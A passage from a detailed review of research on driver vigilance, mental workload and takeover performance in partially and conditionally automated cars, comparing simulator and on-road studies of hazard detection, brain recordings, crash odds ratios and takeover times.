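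The slow groups weren't underloaded, either. They had a car to judge every four seconds, 600 in all, with a third of a second to look at each. A dangerous one appeared every 75 seconds on average, which at 60 mph is every mile and a quarter. The automated car that McWilliams and Ward mention needed its driver once in 150 to 250 miles. If performance follows an upside-down U, all four groups may have been on the overloaded side, and the experiment would not have tested the underloaded side. A group with one parked car every five minutes would have been a better test of boredom, though the researchers would have needed far more drivers or far longer drives to collect enough hits and misses.

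The workload of an automated drive also depends on how much there is to inspect and how seriously the driver takes the job. In Young and Stanton's 1997 simulator, people whose car did all the driving while following another car rated their workload at 19.6. Greenlee's drivers found the work much harder, giving ratings above 50, although their cars did just as much of the driving. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Greenlee's drivers had a stream of parked cars to inspect.

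Pace and predictability affected detection but had no measurable effect on the ratings. Greenlee and colleagues thought the questionnaires might not be sensitive enough. They also raised a more worrying possibility, that drivers do not notice when monitoring has become too difficult for them.

When Rice University announced the results, DeLucia suggested a different cause, saying that people may get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. That may well happen on the road, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. The simulated automation never dealt with a dangerous car, so drivers had no series of successes to make them complacent. The researchers had also taken away their phones and watches and had not told them exactly how long the drive would last. In the paper, the team treats complacency as a separate problem and argues that detection declines even when drivers use the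 system properly.

Mishler and Chen tested the two theories by giving some viewers more to do. One group heard eight simple questions during the 45 minutes, such as whether January is the first month of the year, and answered yes or no aloud. Another group heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph. A third group only watched. If overload causes the decline, either set of questions should make it worse. If underload causes it, both sets should reduce it, and the road questions should reduce it more.

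Neither prediction came true. The general knowledge group caught 98.0 per cent of the hazards, against 94.5 per cent in each of the other two groups, and its detection rate stopped falling after the second quarter. The road questions made no difference. Mishler and Chen proposed that both kinds of question made people more alert, but that looking for a speed limit sign competed with looking for hazards, which cancelled out the benefit. They concluded that exhaustion and disengagement both contribute.

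That is possible, but an explanation that combines two opposing effects can fit nearly any result. The simpler finding is more informative. Eight trivial questions, about one every five or six minutes, cannot have refilled a depleted supply of attention as a half-hour rest did for Mackworth's observers. Like Mackworth's telephone call, they seem to have drawn on attention that people still had but were not using. However, the questions did not reliably prevent responses from slowing. Across all three groups, the average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, and a car at 60 mph travels a little over two metres in that extra 0.08 seconds.

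### Is the decline a product of the display?

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has a more basic complaint about experiments like these. His paper *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) calls the vigilance decrement an iatrogenic disease, meaning one caused by treatment. He argues that experimenters force people to stare at a badly designed display, people sensibly put less effort into it, and psychologists then describe this adaptation as a failure of human attention. Hancock would rather blame the display's designers, and thinks well-designed work should not require this kind of monitoring at all.

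An experiment that Hancock helped run gave the complaint some support. In *Vigilance on the move*, Szalma, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) moved the watching task into a video game, where the observer travels through a three-dimensional scene instead of facing a blank screen. People still found the task stressful, but their detection rate held steady. Szalma and colleagues concluded that whether performance declines "depends upon specific task parameters", and suggested that realistic, moving scenes may protect people from it.

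Greenlee and colleagues replied that their drivers were also moving through a three-dimensional scene and still got worse. They suggested that the length of the task and the pace of events matter in moving scenes just as they do with static displays. This is a good answer to the claim that motion prevents the decline, but a weaker answer to the charge of artificiality, because the parked cars were all the same model in the same grey, appeared at fixed intervals and vanished before the driver reached them. Greenlee and colleagues acknowledged that curved roads, dense traffic and scenic routes might produce different results.

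Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed published experiments on driving vigilance in *Transportation Research Part F* and found that their tasks had little in common with classic vigilance tasks. They also found major differences between the simulator and on-road studies, and concluded that no one had yet established what vigilance consists of in real driving.

*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the artificial viewing time in Greenlee's task matters. The experiment adapted that task for 28 people in Oldenburg, Germany. Each did two one-hour night drives at 80 km/h, one steering by hand against gusts of wind and one with the car in control. Drivers passed a white car at the roadside every four to six seconds, and 12 to 15 per cent of these cars stuck out into the lane. This time each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, until the driver had passed it.

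Accuracy was about 99 per cent in both drives. Response times did not change reliably over the hour as a whole. When the car was in control, however, people responded slightly faster at first and lost that advantage after about twenty minutes. Their response times hardly changed when they steered by hand.

| Experiment | Time to see or respond | One hazard about every | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
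| Greenlee and colleagues (2019) | 0.3 seconds in view | 38 or 75 seconds | 88 per cent at best in the first ten minutes, then falling |
| Mishler and Chen | 5 seconds to respond | 35 seconds | 99 per cent, falling to 94 |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 3.5 seconds in view | 37 seconds | 99 per cent accuracy |

These experiments differ in more than time, but the pattern agrees with Broadbent's 1971 expectation that people would keep detecting signals that stay in view. This is encouraging for the driver approaching the van, who would have it in sight for about as long as Scanlon's drivers had each parked car.

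The result is only partly reassuring. The 99 per cent figure appears to count safe cars as well as dangerous ones. If so, since most of the cars needed no response, drivers could have missed up to about one hazard in twelve. Hazards also arrived roughly every 37 seconds, so drivers had no time to stop expecting them. Making the hazards easy to see removed one artificial feature of Greenlee's task, but they were still artificially frequent, which probably made drivers look better at monitoring than they are.

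Hancock's objection is also a weaker defense of partial automation than it may seem, because Hancock doesn't claim that people monitor well. If monitoring declines because people are forced to watch something that seldom needs them, the design is at fault, and a car that steers itself but requires its driver to watch is a clear example. Hancock and Greenlee disagree mostly about who is to blame and whether the decline would be as large on a motorway as in the laboratory.

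### Brain recordings and the comparison with driving by hand

Detection tasks can themselves keep a driver occupied, so some researchers have looked for signs of inattention in the brain's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the scalp. One such sign is the P3, a positive wave that peaks about a third of a second after a person notices something relevant. Researchers treat its height as a measure of how much attention the person gave the event.

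In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) recorded a brain wave called the P3 in 20 drivers. Each driver completed six drives of about five minutes at different speeds, three by hand and three with partial automation. A tone sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which was one time in five. The automated lane-keeping occasionally drifted a little, so drivers had a reason to watch it. With automation on, drivers rated the drive as less demanding, and their P3 waves were smaller.

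The P3 response to the tones shrank when drivers were freed from steering, which fits malleable attentional resources theory. If attention had a fixed capacity, drivers should have had more of it left for the tones, and the P3 should have grown. The drop appeared within five minutes, which is early for monitoring to have tired the drivers. Solís-Marcos and colleagues interpreted it as an effect of underload, separate from a further decline as the session went on.

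A smaller P3 can also mean that the main task is taking more attention, which leaves less for the tones. If so, monitoring an unreliable system was harder than steering. The drivers rated the automated drives as easier, which is evidence against this explanation, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they were paying attention to the road or thinking about something else. An experimenter could find out by measuring responses to hazards on the road as well as to tones.

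Scanlon and colleagues recorded brain activity during a road task. Alpha waves, which strengthen with mental fatigue, were stronger when the car was in control, and they grew over the hour in both drives. Drivers also had their eyes closed for more of the time with automation, about three times as much by the last ten minutes. On average, they rated their workload 7.0 out of 20 with automation and 8.2 without. These results suggest underload, which is how Scanlon and colleagues explained them.

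Frontal beta waves were also stronger with automation, however, and Scanlon and colleagues cite work linking these to the effort of staying vigilant. The recordings therefore contain evidence that people were drifting off and that they were struggling not to, and perhaps they did both. People with drooping eyelids and stronger alpha waves still responded correctly to nearly all the parked cars. So the recordings show that an hour of monitoring makes people drowsier than an hour of steering, but not that it makes them miss hazards they have three seconds to see. According to Scanlon and colleagues, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, by Körber and colleagues, likewise found bodily signs of fatigue without slower responses to an easy task.

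The 2019 experiment had no drivers who steered by hand, and Greenlee and colleagues recommended comparing manual with automated driving. Greenlee's team later did this with the same kind of 40-minute task. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary, people caught fewer hazards over time whether or not they were steering, but only those with automation became less sensitive and more inclined to raise false alarms. Growing reluctance to report hazards therefore does not explain why they missed more. Because people who steered also caught fewer hazards over time, some of the decline came from looking for parked cars for 40 minutes and would have happened in an ordinary car.

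Changing the extra task can reverse the advantage. In a 2024 student project at Old Dominion University, Luca Brooks had drivers listen for signals while they either steered or monitored a partially automated car. Those who steered were less accurate, and neither group got worse over time. Brooks suggested that steering may have used up attention that the monitoring drivers could spend on listening. This evidence is limited, but it fits the old argument for taking work away from drivers.

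In all of these comparisons, the people driving by hand had a modest workload. They kept their lane on a quiet simulated road, sometimes in a crosswind, while doing one simple side task. This represents ordinary driving rather than overload, so none of these experiments can show that monitoring is as hazardous as being overloaded.

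## What overload does, in manual driving and at takeover

Testing whether monitoring is as hazardous as overload requires some drivers who have too much to do. A 2012 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues came close to meeting this requirement. Drivers approached a traffic cone that required them to change lanes. Some were also playing Twenty Questions, trying to guess an item by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The game takes thought and memory but leaves the eyes and hands free.

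In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review of research on automated driving, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) report that 42 of 50 drivers changed lane when steering by hand with nothing else to do, but only 32 of 50 did so while playing the game.

Merat and colleagues also tried this with the car controlling its own speed and steering. In that condition, 41 of 50 drivers changed lane without the game, and 36 with it. So people who only monitored the car did about as well as people who only drove, and better than people who drove while playing the game. This is a rare direct comparison between monitoring and something like overload, but it is one experiment with one kind of hazard, and a count of lane changes doesn't show how close anyone came to the cone.

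### Busy drivers on real roads

On the road, drivers choose when to pick up a phone, whereas in a simulator the experimenter decides when they have a second task. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) filmed drivers making that choice in the years before smartphones. It fitted 100 cars with sensors and five channels of video and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months, with no experimenter on board and no special instructions to the drivers. The 241 people who drove these cars covered about two million miles and had 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes.

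*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared what drivers were doing just before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing in 20,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving. It reported the results as odds ratios. If drivers were dialling in 1 per cent of the ordinary clips and 2.8 per cent of the clips before crashes and near-crashes, the odds ratio for dialling would be about 2.8.

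| What the driver was doing | Odds ratio for a crash or near-crash |
|---|---|
| Driving while drowsy | 4 to 6 |
| Complex second task | 3 |
| Dialling a hand-held phone | 2.8 |
| Moderately complex second task | 2 |
| Looking away for more than 2 seconds in total | at least 2 |
| Talking or listening on a hand-held phone | 1.3 |
| Checking mirrors and other driving-related glances | 0.45 |

Near-crashes outnumbered crashes by about nine to one, so these ratios mostly reflect close calls. Klauer and colleagues combined the two because the cars moved similarly in both. They also took more clips of ordinary driving from the cars that had more events, which makes it less likely that the ratios merely reflect differences between reckless and careful drivers.

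Drowsy drivers, who were under-alert rather than overloaded, had the highest ratio. Drowsiness appeared in only 4 per cent of ordinary clips but contributed to 22 to 24 per cent of crashes and near-crashes. Second tasks contributed to a similar share of crashes and near-crashes, just over 22 per cent, but appeared in 54 per cent of ordinary clips. Drowsiness was also somewhat more common in light traffic and on divided roads, where driving is least demanding.

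This somewhat supports the idea that low alertness can be as dangerous as overload, but it doesn't show that this is true of monitoring. These people were driving by hand, and many may have been drowsy from poor sleep. An easy road would reveal that drowsiness more than cause it.

### Looking away and thinking hard

Figures like these, which are often cited as evidence about overload, combine two different problems. Drivers have to look at the phone to dial, but while talking they can keep watching the road even though they are thinking about something else. Dialling nearly tripled the odds of a crash or near-crash. The odds ratio for talking was 1.3, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 1.8, so the data are consistent with a substantial added risk from talking or none.

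Looking away is dangerous even when the driver has attention to spare. At 60 mph, a car travels about 54 metres during a two-second glance. Virginia Tech (2006) pointed out that drivers often can't predict when it is safe to look away, because the situation can change too abruptly. Someone reading a message on an empty road has enough attention for driving but is giving it to the phone, so they aren't overloaded in the strict sense.

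Playing Twenty Questions did appear to harm driving, even though drivers could keep their eyes on the road. The most likely reason phone conversations looked safer is that drivers in real traffic can stop talking when it gets difficult, while people in an experiment tend to keep playing. Mental overload may therefore be dangerous when it occurs but fairly uncommon, as Stanton and Marsden argued.

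The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has more recent data on phone use before crashes. Its *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) describes how researchers matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four states to records from safe-driving apps, which log when a driver handles a phone, makes a call or has the screen unlocked. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 8 per cent of two-vehicle crashes and 7 per cent of single-vehicle crashes. The police had recorded phone use in less than 1 per cent.

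Most of this phone use involved screens rather than calls. In 15,301 two-vehicle crashes, the apps logged 590 cases of a driver handling the phone, 534 of an unlocked screen that nobody was touching, and 106 calls. Many of the untouched screens may have been showing a map.

The study shows that police reports miss most phone use, so counts of distracted drivers based on those reports will be far too low. It doesn't show how dangerous phones are, because the researchers had no figure for ordinary driving to compare with the 8 per cent. If the same people use their phones in 8 per cent of all half-minutes at the wheel, the result would show no added risk. The researchers also couldn't tell who was at fault or whether the phone had distracted anyone.

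### How much work automation removes

If overload is dangerous, a system that takes over some of the work should help. De Winter and colleagues' review provides strong evidence that automation lowers the workload drivers report. Across 32 experiments, average workload ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 for systems that controlled both speed and steering. In all 15 experiments that compared such systems with manual driving, drivers reported lower workload with automation.

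The average for automated driving depends a good deal on one team. In the six of the 15 experiments that Young and Stanton ran, ratings ranged from 11 to 24 and averaged about 15. Ratings in the other nine averaged about 28. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and sessions averaged only an hour. The review also included any system that handled both speed and steering, whether or not the driver had to keep watching.

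Automation seems to have freed drivers' eyes more than their attention. Drivers completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen when speed and steering were automated as when they drove manually. De Winter and colleagues found no reliable difference on tasks that didn't involve looking at anything, such as Twenty Questions, although few experiments had tested these. The screen results may therefore mainly show that drivers were willing to look away for longer, which doesn't mean they had more attention available for a hazard.

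Automation can make drivers more or less aware of the road, depending on what they are asked to do with the attention it frees. In one experiment with a real military vehicle, drivers looking for barrels, cones and other targets found 47 per cent of them when the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39 per cent when they drove it themselves. In a simulator, drivers with visual tasks to do inside the car were less likely to notice sheep or police cars beside the road when the car drove itself (63 per cent) than when they drove (77 per cent).

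In two later simulator experiments, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (*The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, 2016) had 24 and then 27 people drive through a town where they had to intervene about every three minutes. Automation reduced physical demand and effort, but people found automated speed control more frustrating than controlling the speed themselves. An overall workload score can hide this, because it averages frustration with five other ratings.

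Drivers in these experiments responded quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian walking into the road, but often failed to respond when the automation failed at low speed. In the first experiment, the car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, and then the automation switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The car rolled through the light unless the driver braked. Drivers could miss an undramatic failure even when they had experienced another failure a few minutes earlier.

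De Winter and colleagues also warn that automation that lowers overall workload can produce sudden bursts of high workload. They quote a 1975 description of supervising automation as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror".

### When automation fails without warning

Such a burst can overload a driver who has been monitoring, because they may have to move a foot to the pedals, judge the car's speed and check the next lane while also working out what has gone wrong and whether to brake or steer. Someone steering by hand already has a foot near the pedals, a feel for the speed and some idea of what is in the next lane.

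Researchers most often cite a small experiment as evidence of this danger. In 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder had 12 people, with an average age of 21, follow another car in the Southampton simulator, steering while adaptive cruise control managed the speed. The drivers solved about 40 per cent more puzzles with cruise control than without it, so they appeared to have attention to spare. When the cruise control then failed without warning, 4 of the 12 hit the car in front.

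With only 12 drivers, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about one in ten to two in three. Accounts of the failure also differ. Young and Stanton wrote that the system failed to detect the other car braking, while de Winter and colleagues, who include Stanton, wrote that it accelerated by mistake. The difference matters because a driver can feel an unexpected acceleration but not a failure to brake. A 2001 follow-up with 20 drivers did compare cruise control with manual driving when the car ahead braked hard, and found more rear-end collisions with cruise control.

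Nilsson's 1995 finding that 80 per cent of collisions with a stationary queue involved cruise control rests on even less data, with only five collisions in all. Four of the ten drivers using cruise control crashed, compared with one of the ten driving manually, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two other emergencies in the same experiment, every driver avoided a crash, and those using cruise control braked slightly sooner.

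A later experiment by Young helps to explain why drivers fail to respond. Forty-four people each experienced two failures, one with only speed automated and one with steering automated too, both just as the car in front began to brake. Twenty-seven responded to the first kind of failure and 25 to the second, which suggests that low workload was not the main problem, since drivers should then have done much worse with both systems on. Practice made a far larger difference. Only 16 drivers responded to their first failure, whichever kind it was, and 36 responded to their second.

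This looks more like complacency than a shrunken supply of attention. After one failure, people knew the system could fail, and most of them were ready for the next. Another simulator experiment, by Strand and colleagues, suggests otherwise. When the car ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning, 43 per cent of drivers with speed and steering automated reached the point where they could no longer avoid a crash, compared with 22 per cent of those with cruise control alone. Each group had only 18 drivers, so neither experiment is conclusive.

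Even drivers who see a hazard can be slow to act on it. Damböck and colleagues timed drivers from their first glance at a hazard until they pressed the brake. When a car ahead braked hard just as the automation failed, drivers took 1.60 seconds after automated driving, compared with 0.85 seconds in manual driving. For a wild animal that the sensors missed, the times were 1.51 and 0.94 seconds. At 60 mph, the difference means the car travels another 15 to 20 metres before the driver brakes.

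These drivers had already looked at the hazard, so not looking can't explain the delay. They may have needed longer to understand the scene, which would count as overload. They may also have waited to see whether the car would brake, or some may have had a foot further from the pedal, and neither of these would count as overload.

De Waard and colleagues had another car cut in 10 centimetres in front of an automated car travelling in a close convoy, and 10 of the 20 drivers never touched the brake. Their average heart rate fell slightly during the event, from 73.4 to 71.9 beats per minute. Sudden overload would probably have raised it, so it seems more likely that these drivers relied on the car to respond.

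Drivers can also judge a system's limits well. Kircher and colleagues put 29 people through several situations in a simulator, including one with a broken-down car. The drivers tended to take control when the automation was likely to reach its limits and to leave it on when it could handle the situation. Monitoring is therefore more likely to work if drivers know what the system can't do.

### When the car asks for help

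Drivers do much better when they are warned in time. In an experiment published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cruise control warned drivers when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system to handle. These drivers stayed about as many seconds away from a collision as drivers without cruise control. The report contrasted this directly with the Southampton result.

Drivers need to be warned early enough to take over. When Flemisch and colleagues made the automation fail two seconds before a bend, with a warning sound at the moment of failure, all five drivers went off the road. Gold and colleagues asked inattentive drivers to take over five or seven seconds before they would have reached a stationary object, and the drivers avoided it.

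Drivers can also learn to wait for a reliable alarm. In Merat and Jamson's *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, 39 people followed another car along a simulated urban road, half of the way by hand and half with the automation in control. The experimenters asked them to keep monitoring throughout. At several points the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle, and an alarm warned of the coming collision. The cause of the braking, such as a vehicle pulling out of a side road, was visible about three seconds before the lead car's brake lights came on.

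When driving manually, people braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead. With automation, they braked 1.9 seconds after it, and in those extra 1.5 seconds a car at 40 mph travels 27 metres. When a vehicle pulled out from the side, 37 of the 39 drivers waited until after the alarm to react. Merat and Jamson could not tell whether people were underloaded and had missed what was happening, or trusted the system and chose to wait. Waiting for an alarm could be fatal in partial automation, where it may never come.

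Most research on takeovers concerns requests for the driver to take over in conditional automation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, though averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

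Times from real cars can be much shorter. The average across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers was 1.14 seconds, though these drivers may have been trained testers who expected trouble. In both settings, most people respond fairly quickly but a few take far longer, and the average doesn't show these slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

Traffic slows a takeover more than conversation does. The table gives average takeover times for the younger drivers in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers had seven seconds between the takeover request and the hazard.

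| Traffic | No second task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 seconds | 2.76 seconds |
| Medium | 3.32 seconds | 3.70 seconds |
| Heavy | 3.52 seconds | 3.66 seconds |

Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to takeover time, while talking added 0.4 seconds at most. Older drivers showed much the same pattern. The delay in traffic is better evidence for overload at takeover than the collisions in the Southampton experiment, because it grew with the number of vehicles the driver had to take into account. The results also suggest that the situation at takeover can matter more than what the driver was doing before.

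The driver approaching the van has about 3.7 seconds before they must start braking hard. If takeover times in Körber's experiment followed a bell curve, about one driver in eight would have taken longer than that in light traffic, and more than four in ten in heavy traffic. Drivers with less time might have hurried. But Körber's drivers had an alarm to prompt them, which the driver approaching the van does not have.

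### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate action, whether or not it is the right one. A driver who immediately brakes hard has a short takeover time, even if a lorry close behind makes braking dangerous.

Gold's experiment shows the trade-off between a quick takeover and a careful one. Drivers given five seconds' warning took over in 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds took 2.89. The first group was faster partly because they checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often, and those checks make a lane change safe. They were also more likely to brake than to steer round the object.

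The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car reaches the hazard. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers in those studies needed an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets allowed about 6 seconds more for the manoeuvre. A budget can also be too long, because a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should estimate how long its driver will need in the current traffic and add a margin. This is hard because the car has to predict which drivers will be slow.

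*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined the speed and quality of takeovers separately, using a simulator at Delft. It analysed 466 requested takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to avoid a collision ahead. The experiment varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did while the car drove. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far drivers felt their ability exceeded the demands of the situation.

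That fits the idea that a driver can notice a hazard quickly but be too overloaded to handle it well. But people rated their spare capacity after each takeover, so a clumsy takeover could have lowered the rating instead of resulting from low capacity. The car had also been driving itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has been monitoring for forty minutes.

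The type of hazard matters too. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) asked 38 people aloud to take over from an automated car, either because a pedestrian was in the road or because a crashed car was blocking a lane. During the automated drive, they had nothing else to do, held a conversation or did a difficult memory task. Takeovers for the pedestrian took longer and varied more, while the conversation and memory task made less difference.

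Those results can't rule out a delay caused by the tasks. The researchers started timing each manoeuvre when the driver first used the controls, so they left out any time lost before that. They also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too coarse to detect differences of a few tenths of a second. The experiment suggests that once drivers have begun to act, a moving pedestrian is harder to deal with than a stationary car. On that evidence, the van is one of the easier hazards, provided the driver notices it.

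### Should the driver have something else to do?

Drivers who only monitor an automated car may grow drowsy, but giving them another task may lead them to stop watching the road. Stanton calls this one of the main dilemmas of automated driving. According to malleable attentional resources theory, which he favours, a non-driving task maintains the driver's attentional capacity but slows the return to driving.

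Some evidence supports the first half of this. In an experiment by Cha, 25 people pressed a switch when a red lamp came on. They took 1.73 seconds when the car was driving itself and 1.06 seconds when they were driving, and many complained of drowsiness after automated sessions of only about ten minutes. The quiz Jarosch and colleagues gave drivers prevented sleepiness but didn't reliably speed up the takeover.

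Pampel and colleagues asked some drivers in a simulator to monitor the road and encouraged others to play a game on a tablet. According to Stanton's summary, those who had been playing seemed better prepared to drive than those who had been monitoring, as long as they had enough time. The car handed back control over either 5 or 50 seconds, with no emergency. Drivers controlled the car better after the longer handover, although the advantage faded after a short period of manual driving.

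That condition limits how far the result applies to the van. Fifty seconds is enough time for a driver to put down a tablet, look around and get used to the controls, and a car at 60 mph travels more than 1.3 kilometres in that time. The driver approaching the van has only a few seconds and gets no request to look up. A game that kept this driver alert would also keep their eyes off the road, and the sight of the van is their only warning.

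The dilemma is therefore much harder in partial automation, where the car may fail without warning and the driver has to be both awake and watching the road, than in conditional automation. If a conditionally automated car reliably requests a takeover in time, the driver can be unaware of the road for a while, and being awake when the request comes may matter more.

Tasks that leave the eyes free look like a compromise, though harder ones may still impair drivers. Mishler and Chen's eight easy questions seemed to help people detect hazards, and a conversation added little to takeover times in Körber's experiment. But in Merat's experiment, five fewer drivers changed lane when they played Twenty Questions in the automated car. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if even a purely mental task takes some attention off the road.

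## Attention and workload in real cars

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt. A driver on a motorway who stops watching a car that steers itself takes a real risk. That risk may make people monitor more carefully, but it may also make monitoring more tiring.

In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) measured how hard monitoring is when people do it as instructed. They had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Eight owned Teslas, and nearly all of these used Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, every day. The other eight had never used driving automation. Everyone drove by hand and with Autopilot on both the Amsterdam ring road, which had constant traffic and slip roads, and a straight, quiet motorway, where they mostly followed a lorry. The researchers repeatedly told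 them to stay attentive, and a safety instructor rode in the passenger seat.

### Ratings and response times

Drivers rated their workload after each ride. They also did a detection-response task, a standard second task for measuring how much attention driving takes. A tone sounded every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button strapped to one finger. Drivers can do this without looking away from the road and with hardly any thought, so a slow press suggests that something else was occupying the driver's mind.

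| Drivers and road | Response by hand | Response with Autopilot | Workload rating by hand | Workload rating with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners, busy road | 491 ms | 548 ms | 48 | 24 |
| Tesla owners, quiet road | 386 ms | 379 ms | 32 | 10 |
| New to automation, busy road | 460 ms | 532 ms | 43 | 43 |
| New to automation, quiet road | 420 ms | 451 ms | 30 | 25 |

On average, drivers responded 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot, although they rated their workload about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. The lower ratings came from the Tesla owners, while people new to automation rated the two kinds of driving about the same. The two measures clearly conflict only for the owners on the ring road, who felt that Autopilot had halved their workload but responded 57 milliseconds more slowly. On the quiet road, Autopilot didn't slow the owners' responses. The groups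 were very small, and response times were available for only six of the eight owners.

The 38-millisecond delay is no great danger in itself, since a car at 60 mph travels only about a metre in that time. But it indicates how much attention drivers had left, and by that measure monitoring took slightly more attention than driving by hand. Road type and conversation had much larger effects. Responses were 99 milliseconds slower on the ring road than on the quiet motorway, and 240 milliseconds slower when the driver was talking. This counts against the idea that monitoring is itself a form of overload, because most people drive by hand with attention to spare and can probably manage a task that takes slightly more.

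The gap between ratings and response times matters because drivers act on how busy they feel. An owner who thinks Autopilot has halved the work may decide they can handle a phone call. The response times suggest that drivers using Autopilot have no more attention to spare than in an ordinary car, and perhaps a little less.

However, people can also respond slowly because they have too little to do rather than too much, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a review that pools 41 studies. Stapel and colleagues had good reasons to rule this out. Their drivers felt no sleepier with Autopilot, used it for only about ten minutes at a time, and didn't respond more slowly as the tones went on. Autopilot also slowed responses by 64 milliseconds on the busy road and only 13 on the quiet one, whereas boredom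 would produce the reverse.

That last point is the most persuasive, although the difference between the roads was not quite statistically significant. The eye tracker failed, so nobody could check where the drivers were looking. The owners' ratings may also partly reflect how much they like the car, since the researchers recruited them from a Tesla owners' forum.

### The same car, with and without monitoring

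Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, came close to measuring separately the effects of giving up steering and giving up monitoring. They recorded the brain activity of 23 adults, all new to automated cars, in a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track in Stuttgart. Each person took three 17-minute rides around a two-kilometre loop at up to 50 km/h, one driving by hand, one with partial automation and one with conditional automation.

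The car drove itself on both automated rides, but people had to supervise it constantly only during the partially automated one. On the other ride, the researchers told them that the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over.

People rated their workload 14 points lower with conditional automation than with manual driving, and 11 points lower than with partial automation. The 3-point difference between partial automation and manual driving was not statistically reliable. People also felt sleepier with conditional automation than with manual driving, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale.

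The brain recordings followed a similar pattern. Compared with manual driving, conditional automation brought weaker theta waves, which strengthen with mental work, and stronger alpha waves, which are a sign of fatigue. Partial automation did not differ reliably from manual driving on any of these measures.

These drivers' workload therefore changed little when they gave up the steering but still had to monitor, and it fell clearly only when they could stop monitoring too. In Young and Stanton's 1997 simulator study, by contrast, workload ratings fell by more than two-thirds when the car took full control. Those drivers had puzzles to solve and may have watched the road less.

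An experiment with 23 people can easily miss a small difference, so these results don't show that partial automation and manual driving are equal. A longer study by Figalová's team, which Vasta and Biondi include in their review, did find a difference. Thirty people drove on real roads for two hours or more and rated their workload similarly in both kinds of driving, but their brains responded less strongly to occasional odd tones when partial automation was on. Solís-Marcos and colleagues had found the same in a simulator. The result is just as ambiguous here, because monitoring may have either reduced the drivers' attention or used more of it.

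### Little change in Utah

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, ran a much larger road experiment at the University of Utah. Their 71 drivers, aged 21 to 64, had never used partial automation before. They drove four cars, a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo, on two interstate highways, one with about nine times as much traffic as the other. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, with the automation either on or off throughout.

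The researchers measured heart rate, which rises with arousal, and variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall with mental effort. Drivers also did the detection-response task, responding to a buzz on the arm instead of a tone. None of the three measures differed reliably between manual driving and partial automation, in either age group or in any of the cars. Afterwards, drivers agreed that they could relax with the automation on, but disagreed that it made the trip boring or let them daydream.

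This is good evidence that people can monitor for 20 minutes without becoming much less alert. The result is also closer to the Dutch one than the two titles suggest. Average response times were slower with automation in seven of the eight combinations of car and age group. The average slowing was about 14 milliseconds, close to the 13 that Stapel and colleagues found on their quiet road. Chance could explain the slowing, but both experiments are consistent with monitoring taking as much attention as driving by hand, or slightly more.

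Lohani and colleagues make the stronger claim that their data provide "extreme evidence" of no difference. They base this on comparing a statistical model that includes automation with one that leaves it out. The model with automation also allowed its effect to vary by car and age group. This kind of comparison penalises a model for each extra effect it allows, so a model with many of them can score much worse even if automation has a small, consistent effect. The result is therefore strong evidence against a complicated pattern but weaker evidence against a slight overall slowing.

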